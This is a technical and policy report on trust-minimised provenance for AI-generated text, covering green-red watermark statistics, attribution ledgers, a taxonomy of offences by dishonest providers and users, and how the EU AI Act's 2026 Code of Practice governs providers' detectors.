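# Trust-Minimised Provenance for AI-Generated Content: Malicious Providers and Malicious Users

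## How a text is traced to an AI provider, and who must be trusted

The provenance of a text is its origin and the history of later changes to it. Developers train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to write like people, which makes a text's origin hard to establish by reading it. Schools, newspapers and courts want to know whether a model wrote a given passage and, if so, whose model it was. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies that offer such models to mark generated text so that a machine can detect it.

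Nobody can put a firm bound on the errors of software that guesses from style alone whether a text is AI-generated. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of GPTZero, a popular tool of this kind, advise against using its results to reprimand students. With tracing, the company that runs the model leaves a trace when it generates the text, and somebody looks for that trace later. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes this as a collaboration between provider and detector, whereas style-based detection is a contest between them. The difficulty with this collaboration is that one company usually does both jobs, so everybody else has to take its answer on trust.

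### The parties

The provider is the company that runs the model. If it uses a watermark, it also holds the secret key on which the watermark depends. The detection service checks whether a submitted text carries the provider's mark or appears in the provider's records. The provider usually runs this service too. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detection protocol meant to withstand a dishonest operator, and does not assume that the provider and the detection service are independent.

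The user prompts the model and may then edit the output, publish it or hand it in. A requester is whoever submits a text to the detection service, e.g. a school, an editor or a company checking its own files. The accused person is anyone a positive answer would hurt, even if they never used the model.

When a school submits a student's essay to a provider's detector, the school is the requester and the student is the accused. The student may well want to submit the essay herself, but the provider decides whether she can. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies three companies that had imperceptible watermarks in use in September 2025, across text, images and audio: Google, Meta and Amazon. Of these, only Amazon let the public query its detector. Anthropic has since begun to mark Claude's text, but only approved organisations can use its detector (Anthropic,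 *How Claude marks AI-generated content*).

### Metadata, logs and watermarks

A provider can leave its trace beside the text, in a database of its own, or in the words themselves.

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content. The leading standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and the Associated Press. The standard's unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a set of signed assertions about an item's origin, its edits and any AI involvement, with a cryptographic link to the item itself. Any requester can check a manifest because doing so requires no secret. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a valid signature establishes which key signed the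 metadata and that nobody has altered the metadata since. It does not establish that the metadata is true, so a manifest that names a human author can pass the check even if a model produced the content.

C2PA metadata, called a manifest, is stored in the file, so it is lost when someone copies text from a chat window into an essay. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths also strip it from images. The C2PA specification has a workaround for plain text, which encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, so that copying the text also copies the manifest. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that this use of the characters violates the Unicode standard's requirements, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains the standard.

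The workaround is also easy to defeat. A software library that implements it includes a function that strips out the hidden characters. The library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, notes that the specification reserves the method for cases where no other embedding is feasible. A hash, a short digest computed from the text, ties the manifest to the visible words, so the hash no longer matches if someone changes even one word.

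A provider can instead log a copy or a compact fingerprint of everything its model produces. When a requester submits a text, the provider searches the log for it. The search needs only the wording, so it still works after the text has been copied. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content lists logging and fingerprinting as an optional addition to signed metadata and watermarks, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. A Mondaq summary of an earlier draft described logging as the fallback where the other techniques are unreliable, and gave text as the example. The requester must trust the provider, which could add an entry, delete one, or falsely report that a search found nothing, because the requester sees only the answer.

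A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which someone with the right key can test for. It survives copying because it is in the words themselves. Susser and colleagues note that a watermark for AI text should remain detectable after a fair amount of alteration, whereas a digital signature should become invalid when anyone alters the document. Google's SynthID and Claude's text watermark are both of this kind.

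### How a green-red watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, typically from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, and a watermark biases this draw.

Much later work on text builds on the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Its keyed form uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. The same key and input always give the same output, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key. Before drawing each token, the provider's software feeds the function the last few tokens and uses the output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, half and half in the simplest setting. The software then adds a fixed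 bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so no token is permanently green.

The bonus has more effect when several next words are plausible. With δ = 2, a value from the 2023 experiments, each green token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and one of them is green, the green word's chance rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After "Barack", however, the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent. Even if "Obama" is red, it will still appear more than 99 per cent of the time. Such predictable text, which researchers call low-entropy, is hard to watermark. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words are likely candidates for substitution.

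Someone with the key can test a text without the language model by recomputing each token's colour from the tokens before it and counting the green ones. About half the tokens will be green by chance if the writer doesn't know the key, and more will usually be green if the marked model wrote the text.

### A worked test

Take a text of 200 tokens. Chance alone predicts 100 green tokens, and suppose the detector counts 140. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the excess with a z-score:

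z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In the example, the green count is 40 / √50, or about 5.7, standard deviations above the level expected by chance.

Converting a z-score into a probability uses the bell curve as an approximation. Luan and colleagues use the exact binomial test, which avoids the approximation by adding the probabilities of every result from 140 to 200 heads in 200 fair coin tosses. The sum is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 130 million. This p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least that high. It is not the probability that the student is innocent, which also depends on how many honest essays the school submits and on whether the operator ran the test as declared.

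Someone must decide beforehand how high a score counts as positive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 129 green tokens. At that threshold, the test wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts (its false-positive rate), so a service that tests a million human essays should expect to flag about thirty of them.

A higher threshold flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more marked ones. The 2023 experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and roughly 500 marked texts of about 200 tokens for each setting. With δ = 2 and an even split, the test caught 98.4 per cent of marked texts at a threshold of z = 4 and 97.8 per cent at z = 5. With the bonus cut to δ = 1, it caught 76.7 and 50.4 per cent. Most of the misses at δ = 2 were low-entropy passages, typically where the model reproduced memorised text nearly word for word. A text shorter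 than 16 tokens cannot reach z = 4 even if every token is green.

Those experiments also cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, because 500 texts are far too few, although no run produced more than one false positive. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the z-score is imprecise and flags more unmarked text than the nominal rate implies. According to the same paper, even the binomial test is strictly valid only if the scheme colours each token independently, which it does not do when it splits the vocabulary into lists of fixed size. Repetition can also inflate the score. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name forty times gains forty green tokens from one chance assignment, unless the detector counts each repeated pair once. A requester who receives only a "positive" result cannot tell whether the operator took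 any of these precautions.

### Commitments, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers some tools for checking an operator who will not reveal a secret.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret in advance without revealing it. For instance, a provider could hash its watermarking key together with a long random number and publish the result. Nobody can work out the key from the hash, and the provider cannot later find a different key that fits. Unless a provider has committed to its key before seeing a text, it could search for a key that makes the text test positive even though the text is unwatermarked. At a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, about one random key in 30,000 will do this for any given text of ordinary length, and a computer can try that many keys quickly.

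In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Fairoze and colleagues state the standard security requirement that even an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of his choice cannot produce a valid signature for a new message. If a detection service signs its answers, a requester can show a third party what the service answered, though the answer may still be wrong.

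A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A provider could use one to show that a text has 140 green tokens under the key it committed to in March, without revealing the key. The checker runs a public verification procedure, which a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. The proof would not show whether the provider ever used that key to generate text, or whether somebody arranged the green tokens by other means.

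### What the key holder alone controls

Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe two ways to run their watermark. The provider can publish the colouring rule, so that anyone can run the test without trusting a detection service. Or it can keep the key secret behind an interface, which makes the mark harder to remove because users don't know which tokens are red. The same key both makes the mark and tests for it, so publishing it would also let anyone put the mark into text that no model wrote, as Fairoze and colleagues point out. Enough of these forgeries would make a positive result worthless. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep the key secret, and then only they can run the test.

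The provider alone decides whether to mark its output at all. OpenAI developed a text watermark but chose not to deploy it. Its stated worries included false positives and ease of removal, according to Fábrega and colleagues, who also cite a survey in which 30 per cent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked its output. Once a watermark is in use, the key holder sets the detection threshold, decides whose requests to answer, and usually reads every text submitted, while nobody else can repeat the test. The key holder can also produce a marked text and falsely attribute it to someone. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a company in court over an offensive text that its own model may have produced, and say it would be unreasonable to let that company alone report whether the watermark is there.

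In a trust-minimised design, a wrong answer is either impossible or provable, and the designers state what the requester must still take on trust. The requester of an ordinary detection service must trust the operator to use the declared key, count correctly, report the true count and keep the submitted text confidential. Luan and colleagues remove the need for this trust with a commitment to the key, a proof of each answer, and a way to submit text in disguised form. Their protocol cannot force the service to answer. Even when it does answer, a positive result supports provenance only if the provider has confined the key to its declared system and the person who produced the text did not assemble it by querying the detector until it tested positive.

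## Defining false accusation, false denial and forgery

Calling a detection service's answer false requires a true answer to compare it with. A watermark test cannot supply one, since a high green count is only evidence about where a text came from. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, take the true answer from a hypothetical record of everything the model has generated, and judge a watermark by how closely its detector matches that record. This gives "false positive" and "false negative" exact meanings when users misbehave, but misbehaviour by the provider needs a separate definition.

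### The ledger and what counts as the model's text

Song and Shahabi call the record a ledger. It holds every prompt sent to the model and every response, in order, and nobody can remove or alter an entry. An attribution function uses the ledger to return 1 if a text is attributable to the ledger's owner and 0 otherwise.

The ledger serves only to define right answers, and Song and Shahabi give several reasons why a provider should not keep a real one. It would contain private conversations that might leak, and data protection law would make it burdensome to store. Some services, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, offer customers "zero data retention". For the public to check texts against the ledger, the provider would also have to share all of it and update it constantly. A watermark replaces the ledger with a short key that the provider fixes before the first prompt arrives.

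The obvious attribution function returns 1 for any text that appears word for word in some response. A user can defeat it with a prompt that begins "copy:", because the model will repeat whatever follows. In Song and Shahabi's example, one such prompt would make a page of *The Hobbit* attributable to the AI company. They therefore add a selection rule that takes the prompt, the response so far and the passage in question, and returns whether the passage counts. A passage that counts in one entry counts for the whole ledger, and later entries cannot reverse that.

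A good selection rule has a property called attribution soundness. A rule is sound if, for any text fixed before the ledger begins, an adversary who knows the text and can send the model any feasible number of prompts has only a negligible chance of making that text attributable. "Negligible" here means that the chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, grows.

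One sound rule counts a passage only if the model had a probability of at most 2^−α of writing it, given everything that came before. Song and Shahabi prove that, under this rule, a text fixed in advance becomes attributable in a ledger of T tokens with probability at most T × 2^−α. With α = 100 and a ledger of 10¹⁵ tokens, that is less than one in 10¹⁵. Conversely, they prove that a rule is unsound if it counts even one passage that the model writes with non-negligible probability, because the adversary can send the prompt that produces it. Soundness also means that if two companies ran the same model, almost certainly no passage would be attributable to both.

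### Three entries and four texts

Suppose a ledger has three entries. In the first, a user asks why the Hanseatic League declined, and the model writes a 200-token paragraph. In the second, a user asks for the capital of Peru, and the model answers "Lima". In the third, a user types "copy:" followed by a 200-token letter that a woman named Maria wrote in 2019, and the model repeats the letter exactly.

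If the limit is 2^−100 and the model had the equivalent of four equally likely choices at each token of the first response, the paragraph had a probability of 2^−400 and easily qualifies. A quotation of fewer than 50 tokens from it would not. If the model copied each token of Maria's letter with 99.9 per cent certainty, the whole copy had a probability of 82 per cent and does not qualify. "Lima" does not qualify either.

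| Submitted text | Every passage counts, exact match | Only improbable passages count, exact match | Only improbable passages count, up to 20 tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Hanseatic paragraph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same paragraph with 12 tokens replaced | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated essay by a human | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maria's letter | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows robust attribution, which also counts texts that are close to a qualifying passage. The two columns before it show verbatim attribution. The measure of closeness chosen here is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. This measure is crude, because if the student inserts one word in the middle of the paragraph, everything after it shifts by one place and the count finds about a hundred differences. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for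 Language Models via Robust Signatures*, concede that Hamming distance may not capture many of the ways people remove watermarks.

A search of the provider's log would find Maria's letter. A watermark test would probably be negative, because copied text is too predictable to carry much of a watermark. Under the probability rule, the negative result is correct even though the model output those exact words.

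### Faithfulness

Song and Shahabi call a watermark faithful if its detector agrees with a chosen attribution function. They define this through an experiment:

1. The provider's software generates the watermarking key at random.
2. A user sends prompts to the marked model and texts to the detector, as many as feasible computation allows.
3. The user outputs a text, ζ.
4. The user wins if the detector's answer on ζ differs from the attribution function's answer at that moment.

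The scheme is faithful if every such user has a negligible chance of winning:

Pr[Ver(ζ) ≠ R(ζ)] ≤ negl(λ)

Here Ver is the detector's answer, R is the answer of the robust attribution function, and λ is the security parameter. A false positive occurs when Ver is 1 and R is 0, and a false negative occurs when Ver is 0 and R is 1. Under the rule in the table's last column, a positive result for Maria's letter or the unrelated essay would be a false positive, and a negative result for either version of the Hanseatic paragraph would be a false negative.

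The green-red test does not meet this standard, because its false-positive rate does not shrink as the key gets longer. A user who keeps submitting unrelated human texts should find a false positive within a feasible number of tries.

Pseudorandom codes are error-correcting codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and watermarks built on them come closer. Song and Shahabi show that a strong version of these codes gives a faithful watermark for a toy language model in which every bit is a fair coin toss. The scheme is not faithful for a real model, which gives some words higher probability than others. The unevenness corrupts part of the embedded signal, so the detector has to tolerate that damage as well as the user's edits. An attacker can ask the model for random bits, which carry the signal undamaged, and then make enough edits to use up the whole tolerance. The result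 differs from the original by more than the attribution function permits, yet the detector still accepts it.

The fallback is to bound the detector's decisions with a strict attribution function and a lenient one. If the strict function permits 20 replacements and the lenient one permits 40, the detector must accept a text with 15 replacements and reject one with 50, but it may accept or reject a text with 30.

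The growth of the ledger can also reverse a correct result. A student could check her essay on Monday, get a correct negative, and find on Friday that the model has since written something very similar. Song and Shahabi prove that no watermark can be faithful unless such reversals are negligibly rare. A user who watches a response appear piece by piece can still cause one deliberately. He waits until one more token would complete a qualifying passage, guesses that token, and submits the passage before the model generates it. Song and Shahabi prevent this by allowing queries only at the ends of fixed-length blocks.

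### Honest writers who have read model output

Most earlier work sets a weaker requirement. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) lists soundness as one of four properties a useful watermark must have, meaning that the detector must not find marks in text that the marked model did not generate. The usual formal definition covers only text that is independent of the key. It works well for a writer who has never seen the model's output, since her choice of words cannot depend on a secret random key.

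Song and Shahabi consider this too narrow, because we can no longer assume that writers have had no contact with marked models. Marked text depends on the key, and anything a reader borrows from it also depends on the key. In a green-red scheme, a borrowed phrase of more than a few words keeps most of its colours, because each colour depends only on nearby tokens.

Suppose a student reads several marked answers and then writes a passage of 200 tokens, 60 of which are in phrases she has picked up and keep their colours. If 70 per cent of those 60 are green, as in the earlier example of 140 green tokens in 200, and half of the rest are green by chance, the expected number of green tokens rises from 100 to 112. Her chance of reaching the z = 4 threshold of 129 rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 120. The usual soundness guarantee does not apply to her because her text is no longer independent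 of the key. Under faithfulness, however, a positive result is an error as long as her passage is not close to anything in the ledger.

Lin and colleagues add that even entirely human writing may come to correlate with watermarking keys as marked text spreads. They also accept that the older definition suits some uses. A company that removes its own model's output from its training data loses little if it also discards a few human texts. Such errors matter much more when a school punishes students based on a positive result.

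Forgery is the deliberate version of the same error. In Lin and colleagues' definition, the attacker can collect marked responses and consult the detector, and succeeds by producing a text that tests positive but is not close to any response he received. He might put a company's mark on harmful content to frame the company for it. Closeness matters because a mark that survives small edits also survives when someone changes a few words to make a harmless text offensive, as *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) points out.

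### When the provider is the adversary

All these definitions treat the user as the only adversary and assume that the provider generates the key honestly, marks its responses and runs the detector as specified. Song and Shahabi even interpret the user in the faithfulness experiment as honest, consulting the detector only for its intended purpose, and they treat attackers who exploit a public detection key separately. Assuming an honest provider is normal in this field. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a standard arrangement in which a school, employer or court submits a text to a service that holds the secret keys and returns the result.

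Researchers on copyright watermarks faced the problem of dishonest key holders decades earlier. Sellers would put a different watermark in each customer's copy so that a pirated copy could be traced to its buyer. Because the seller knew the marks, it could frame an honest buyer by distributing a copy with that buyer's mark. *On the (In)security of Two Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (2008) explains that a dishonest buyer could also claim to have been framed this way. *Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol* (2008) credits Qiao and Nahrstedt with first pointing out this "customer's rights problem" in 1998. The remedy was a protocol in which only the buyer knows the final marked copy. This does not work for language models, because the provider generates the marked text and sees it before the user does.

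None of these works defines a malicious provider in full. The definition and table of offences below are original to this report and combine concerns that the works raise separately. Other writers might choose different definitions and categories.

A malicious provider can abuse its control over the key, log, threshold, marking and answers, and its access to every query. A provider may lack some of these powers. For example, a provider that keeps no log cannot falsify one, and a provider using the protocol of Luan and colleagues cannot read queries because it receives them only in disguised form.

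The powers are most dangerous if the provider can still use them after seeing the text. A human essay that scores z = 2.3 becomes a positive if the provider then announces a threshold of 2. According to *Robust protocols for proving ownership of images* (2000), counterfeit claims to own an image mostly exploit the same kind of freedom, in the choice of signature or watermarking method. A provider loses this freedom for texts written after it has published its test, its threshold and a commitment to its key. Similarly, *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) requires the accuser in a dispute over a stolen AI model to have made a timestamped commitment before the disputed model existed.

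Older texts get less protection because the provider can search for an incriminating key before it commits to one. Finding a key that flags two chosen essays from 2019 would take about a billion tries, which is feasible, but finding one that flags ten would be infeasible. The certification procedure in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which concerns audits of private AI models, has a similar weakness because the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model.

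What counts as winning depends on the offence. With a wrong answer, the provider wins if the requester accepts it and nobody can later prove it wrong. Because outsiders cannot see the ledger, Luan and colleagues compare each answer with the result that the declared test gives under the committed key. An honest answer can meet this standard and still disagree with the ledger, for instance when a human essay scores above the threshold by chance. The provider also wins if it withholds answers or leaves out promised marks and nobody can prove it, or if it learns the contents of a text that the requester wanted to keep private.

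| Offender | Offence | What the offender does | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | False accusation | Gives a positive answer about a text its model did not produce | Control of the answer, or a choice of key or threshold after seeing the text |
| Provider | False denial | Gives a negative answer about a text that should test positive under the declared rules | Control of the answer, a different key, or a deleted log entry |
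| Provider | Refusal | Gives no answer, or answers only some requesters | Control of access to the detector |
| Provider | Inconsistent answers | Gives different requesters different answers about the same text | Requesters who cannot compare or prove what they received |
| Provider | Silent omission | Leaves the mark out of output it has promised to mark | Control of the model's software |
| Provider | Reading submitted texts | Keeps or exploits what requesters send | Queries that contain the plain text |
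| User | Evasion | Alters model output until it no longer tests positive | Time, or a paraphrasing tool |
| User | Forgery | Produces a text that tests positive although the model did not write it | Samples of marked text, detector answers, or a leaked key |
| User | Framing | Passes off a marked or forged text as the work of another person, or blames the provider for it | A mark that does not show who prompted the model |
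| User | Probing | Submits many variants of a text to learn how the detector responds | Cheap and plentiful queries |
| User | False complaint | Accuses an honest provider of an answer it never gave, or calls a correct answer wrong | Answers that the provider has not signed |
| Both | Collusion | The provider supplies unmarked output, detector answers or the key, and the user exploits them | A shared interest in the result |

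A requester cannot tell several of these offences apart. If a school gets a negative result for an essay that a model wrote, the provider may have lied or left out the watermark, or the student may have paraphrased the essay. Silent omission can also help a provider avoid blame. Fairoze and colleagues want a provider to be able to refute an accusation by showing that a text lacks its watermark, but a provider that sometimes omits the watermark could use the same argument to disown harmful text that its model wrote.

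If a provider signs its answers, two requesters who receive contradictory answers can prove the contradiction if they compare them, and a requester cannot pass off an invented answer as the provider's. Signatures do not help when the provider refuses to answer, because there is nothing to sign.

Collusion undermines any defence that relies on the provider and the user having opposed interests. A provider could sell unmarked output to a favoured customer, or lend its key to someone who wants to frame a rival. It could also open an account on its own service and act as the user. Unforgeability does not protect against collusion, because its definition covers only attackers without the secret key.

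### From a text to a person

A school usually wants to know whether a particular student used a model, and even a correct positive does not settle that. Suppose the exact copy of the Hanseatic paragraph is submitted under the name of a student called Daniel, and the detector correctly flags it. The green count would be the same whether Daniel prompted the model, he copied the paragraph from a friend or from a website that published it without a label, or a classmate generated it and handed it in under his name.

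No anonymous mark can separate these possibilities. When Anthropic announced its text watermark, it said that the mark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a specific person, organisation or chat. Anthropic also says on its support page that text can carry the mark when Claude has only proofread, translated or summarised what somebody else wrote, and that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

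A provider could instead use a mark that identifies the user. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a scammer whose chatbot tricks victims into sending money. Detecting that a model wrote the messages does little good if the scammer can move to another platform, whereas a mark containing an account number would let the provider cut off the account or help the police. Cohen and colleagues' scheme embeds such a number, although it needs longer excerpts than simple detection does. If several users combine their outputs, the scheme identifies at least one of them and no innocent user.

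Even so, the number identifies an account, which its owner may share or a thief may steal. The guarantee also covers only attacks by dishonest users. A provider that can embed any customer's number could put it into its own text, which is the customer's rights problem again.

Lin and colleagues propose a different aid, a watermark that lets the detector recover the model's original wording. An instructor could compare that wording with the submitted essay to judge whether the student's use of the model was permissible. Lin and colleagues say this would also ensure that the student saw the recovered text. However, the formal guarantee applies to whoever produced the essay, so the instructor would still have to establish that the student produced it.

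Even if the instructor establishes it, she may not know how much of the work was the student's. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with a person's intellectual contribution, even if detection were perfect. A researcher who spends months on an argument and has a model polish the prose could test positive, while someone who takes the whole argument from a model and rewrites it by hand could test negative.

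## The EU Code of Practice and what it asks of a provider's detector

Before August 2026, a provider could decide whether to mark its text and whether to let anyone check for the mark. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that serve the European market to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that embeds a mark but offers no means of detecting it does not comply.

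The Act requires these techniques to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a particular one. The detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view the next day.

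Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, which already let the public query its detector in 2025, is not on the list.

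New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026). The duties now apply to both. The Code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027.

The guidelines interpret the Act but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that formal adoption had to wait for the translations. By 5 November, the download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), had the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

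### Which text a provider must mark

The Code distinguishes free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, from containerised text, such as a PDF or a Word file. The provider must normally add both signed metadata and a watermark to containerised text. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

The watermark is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The drafters thought current techniques could mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the limit to fall. They did not say what error rate counts as basic. In the green-red experiments described earlier, detection at about that length depended heavily on how strongly the software favoured green tokens, and the Code leaves unclear whether a weak setting would pass.

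Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers do not have to mark source code, single words and captions, or messages that pass only between machines. The guidelines also exempt standard editing, which includes grammar correction and AI translation, but not summaries or paraphrases that go beyond minor polishing. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has a model translate it into English, the provider does not have to mark the translation.

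Under the Code, a provider may also log its outputs where suitable, such as for text, but a log cannot replace the watermark. The provider must log only outputs, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. A user who plans to pass off an output as their own work could presumably use that control to keep the output out of the log.

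The guidelines also say that providers should not process information about a text's creator for marking or detection. This appears to exclude watermarks that contain an account number, at least as a way of complying with Article 50(2).

### Who may query the detector and what they receive

A signatory may offer detection as a published specification, as software or as an online service. A provider that wants to keep its watermarking key secret has good reason to choose the online service. The European Commission prefers detectors that run on the requester's own device, but it lets providers use their own solutions until a suitable standard for watermarks exists.

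Under the Code, detection must be free. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run. It may never charge regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations, and it may not cap their requests.

If the public may see a system's output, the public must normally have access to the detector. However, a provider may restrict its watermark detector for free-form text to the extent that the detector is less reliable and "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". It must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, who are much the same organisations that always get free access. Under a restriction such as Anthropic's, a school can qualify for access but a student it accuses cannot. The restriction must end when more reliable detectors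 become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which require means of detection to be available to people potentially exposed to the content. Their section on detection has no exception for text, although it lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

The provider must give anyone with access to the detector a result that is easy to understand and, where feasible, indicates whether the detector found metadata, a watermark or something else. The provider may also state how much of the text its model wrote, but it need not disclose the score, the threshold or the false-positive rate. On request, users can download the result with a digital signature, a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detection service and a timestamp.

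The Code also restricts the provider to using a submitted text only to look for marks, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing abuse and for improvements the user has agreed to. The provider must delete the text immediately after the test. The Code encourages, but does not require, designs in which the requester uploads only a derivative that does not reveal the text's content.

### Testing and interoperability

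A signatory must test its marking and detection before it puts a system on the market, and regularly afterwards. It must measure error rates on its own marked output and on other content, across various lengths and subjects. It must also test whether an attacker can remove the mark or copy it into other content, and whether the mark survives ordinary changes such as swapped words, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.

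The Code calls for low error rates without setting a maximum. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that common benchmarks do not exist yet, so providers will at first use their own methods. They may invite independent experts but do not have to. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can request a signatory's documentation and access to its marking and detection systems.

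The Commission published a second draft of the Code on 5 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. In its response, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, proposed that signatories publish summaries of their test results, or at least give the relevant documents to anyone who asked, subject to trade secrets. The final text contains neither duty, so a student accused of using AI cannot find out how often a detector wrongly flags human-written essays unless the provider chooses to publish the figure. WITNESS was still calling for public reporting and independent oversight when Article 50 took effect.

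WITNESS also criticised the second draft on privacy, but its objection was about signed metadata, not the detection service. The draft had privacy rules for watermarks and logs but none for metadata. WITNESS argued that data protection law leaves it unclear what counts as personal data in metadata. It proposed that metadata contain no personally identifiable information by default, and that signatories could remove such information from provenance records at the request of the person concerned.

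The final text partly addresses this criticism. The Code now encourages signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", and any such information they include must comply with data protection law. But it has no firm rule against including personal information by default and no explicit exception allowing its removal on request. Tech Policy Press' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now in Effect* welcomes the final provisions on private detection but objects that detailed provenance information remains optional. These points make little difference to text that has been copied and pasted.

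The interoperability rules address a more practical problem. A requester who does not know which model might have written a text has to query each provider's detector separately. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these remedies, or something comparable:

- a standard interface that sends a query to the relevant detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
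- a shared detection service that any signatory can join

Each remedy affects how much a requester has to trust. If an interface sends an essay to twenty detectors, twenty companies may receive the text. If each detector has a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the chance that at least one flags a human essay rises to about 6 in 10,000. A signpost avoids both problems, but an attacker can also read it and may be able to remove it or copy it into another text.

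### The provider's offences under the Code

The Code covers most of the provider offences defined earlier, though often through duties that outsiders cannot see a provider perform.

| Offence | Rule in the Code | What outsiders can detect | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Detection must be reliable, with low error rates | Wrong answers about texts whose origin they know | The answer about a disputed text |
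| False denial | As above, and a replacement detector must recognise older marks | Negative results for text they generated themselves | The answer about a disputed text |
| Refusal | Verified experts must have access; others may have none for free-form text | The refusal itself | The provider's judgement of who qualifies |
| Inconsistent answers | No specific rule, but requesters can download signed results | Contradictory results, if requesters compare them | The provider's explanation of the contradiction |
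| Silent omission | Text above 200 tokens must carry a watermark, unless exempt | Widespread omission | Marking of output they cannot sample |
| Reading submitted texts | The provider may use a text only for detection, with limited exceptions, and must then delete it | Very little | Deletion and confidentiality |

A signed result helps guard against some of these offences. Suppose a school receives a signed positive result for an essay and gives the student a copy. She can check the signature with the provider's public key and compare the hash in the result with the hash of her own file. If both match, the school did not invent the result or submit a different essay.

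The result may still be wrong. If the provider counted an unremarkable 104 green tokens out of 200 and reported a positive anyway, the signature would be just as valid. To prove the result wrong, the student would need evidence about the key, the threshold and the count, but the Code does not require the signed result to contain any of them.

Contradictory answers are easier to expose only if both requesters submitted identical files, because a single extra space changes the hash. Even then, the provider could say it had updated its detector between the queries.

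Researchers can look for silent omission by generating text themselves. Suppose one generates fifty long answers and submits them to a detector that catches 98 per cent of marked texts. If the provider marks everything, she should expect about one miss. If it leaves the mark out of a tenth of its output, she should expect about six. This method fails if the provider omits the mark only for a favoured customer, because the researcher never sees that customer's output.

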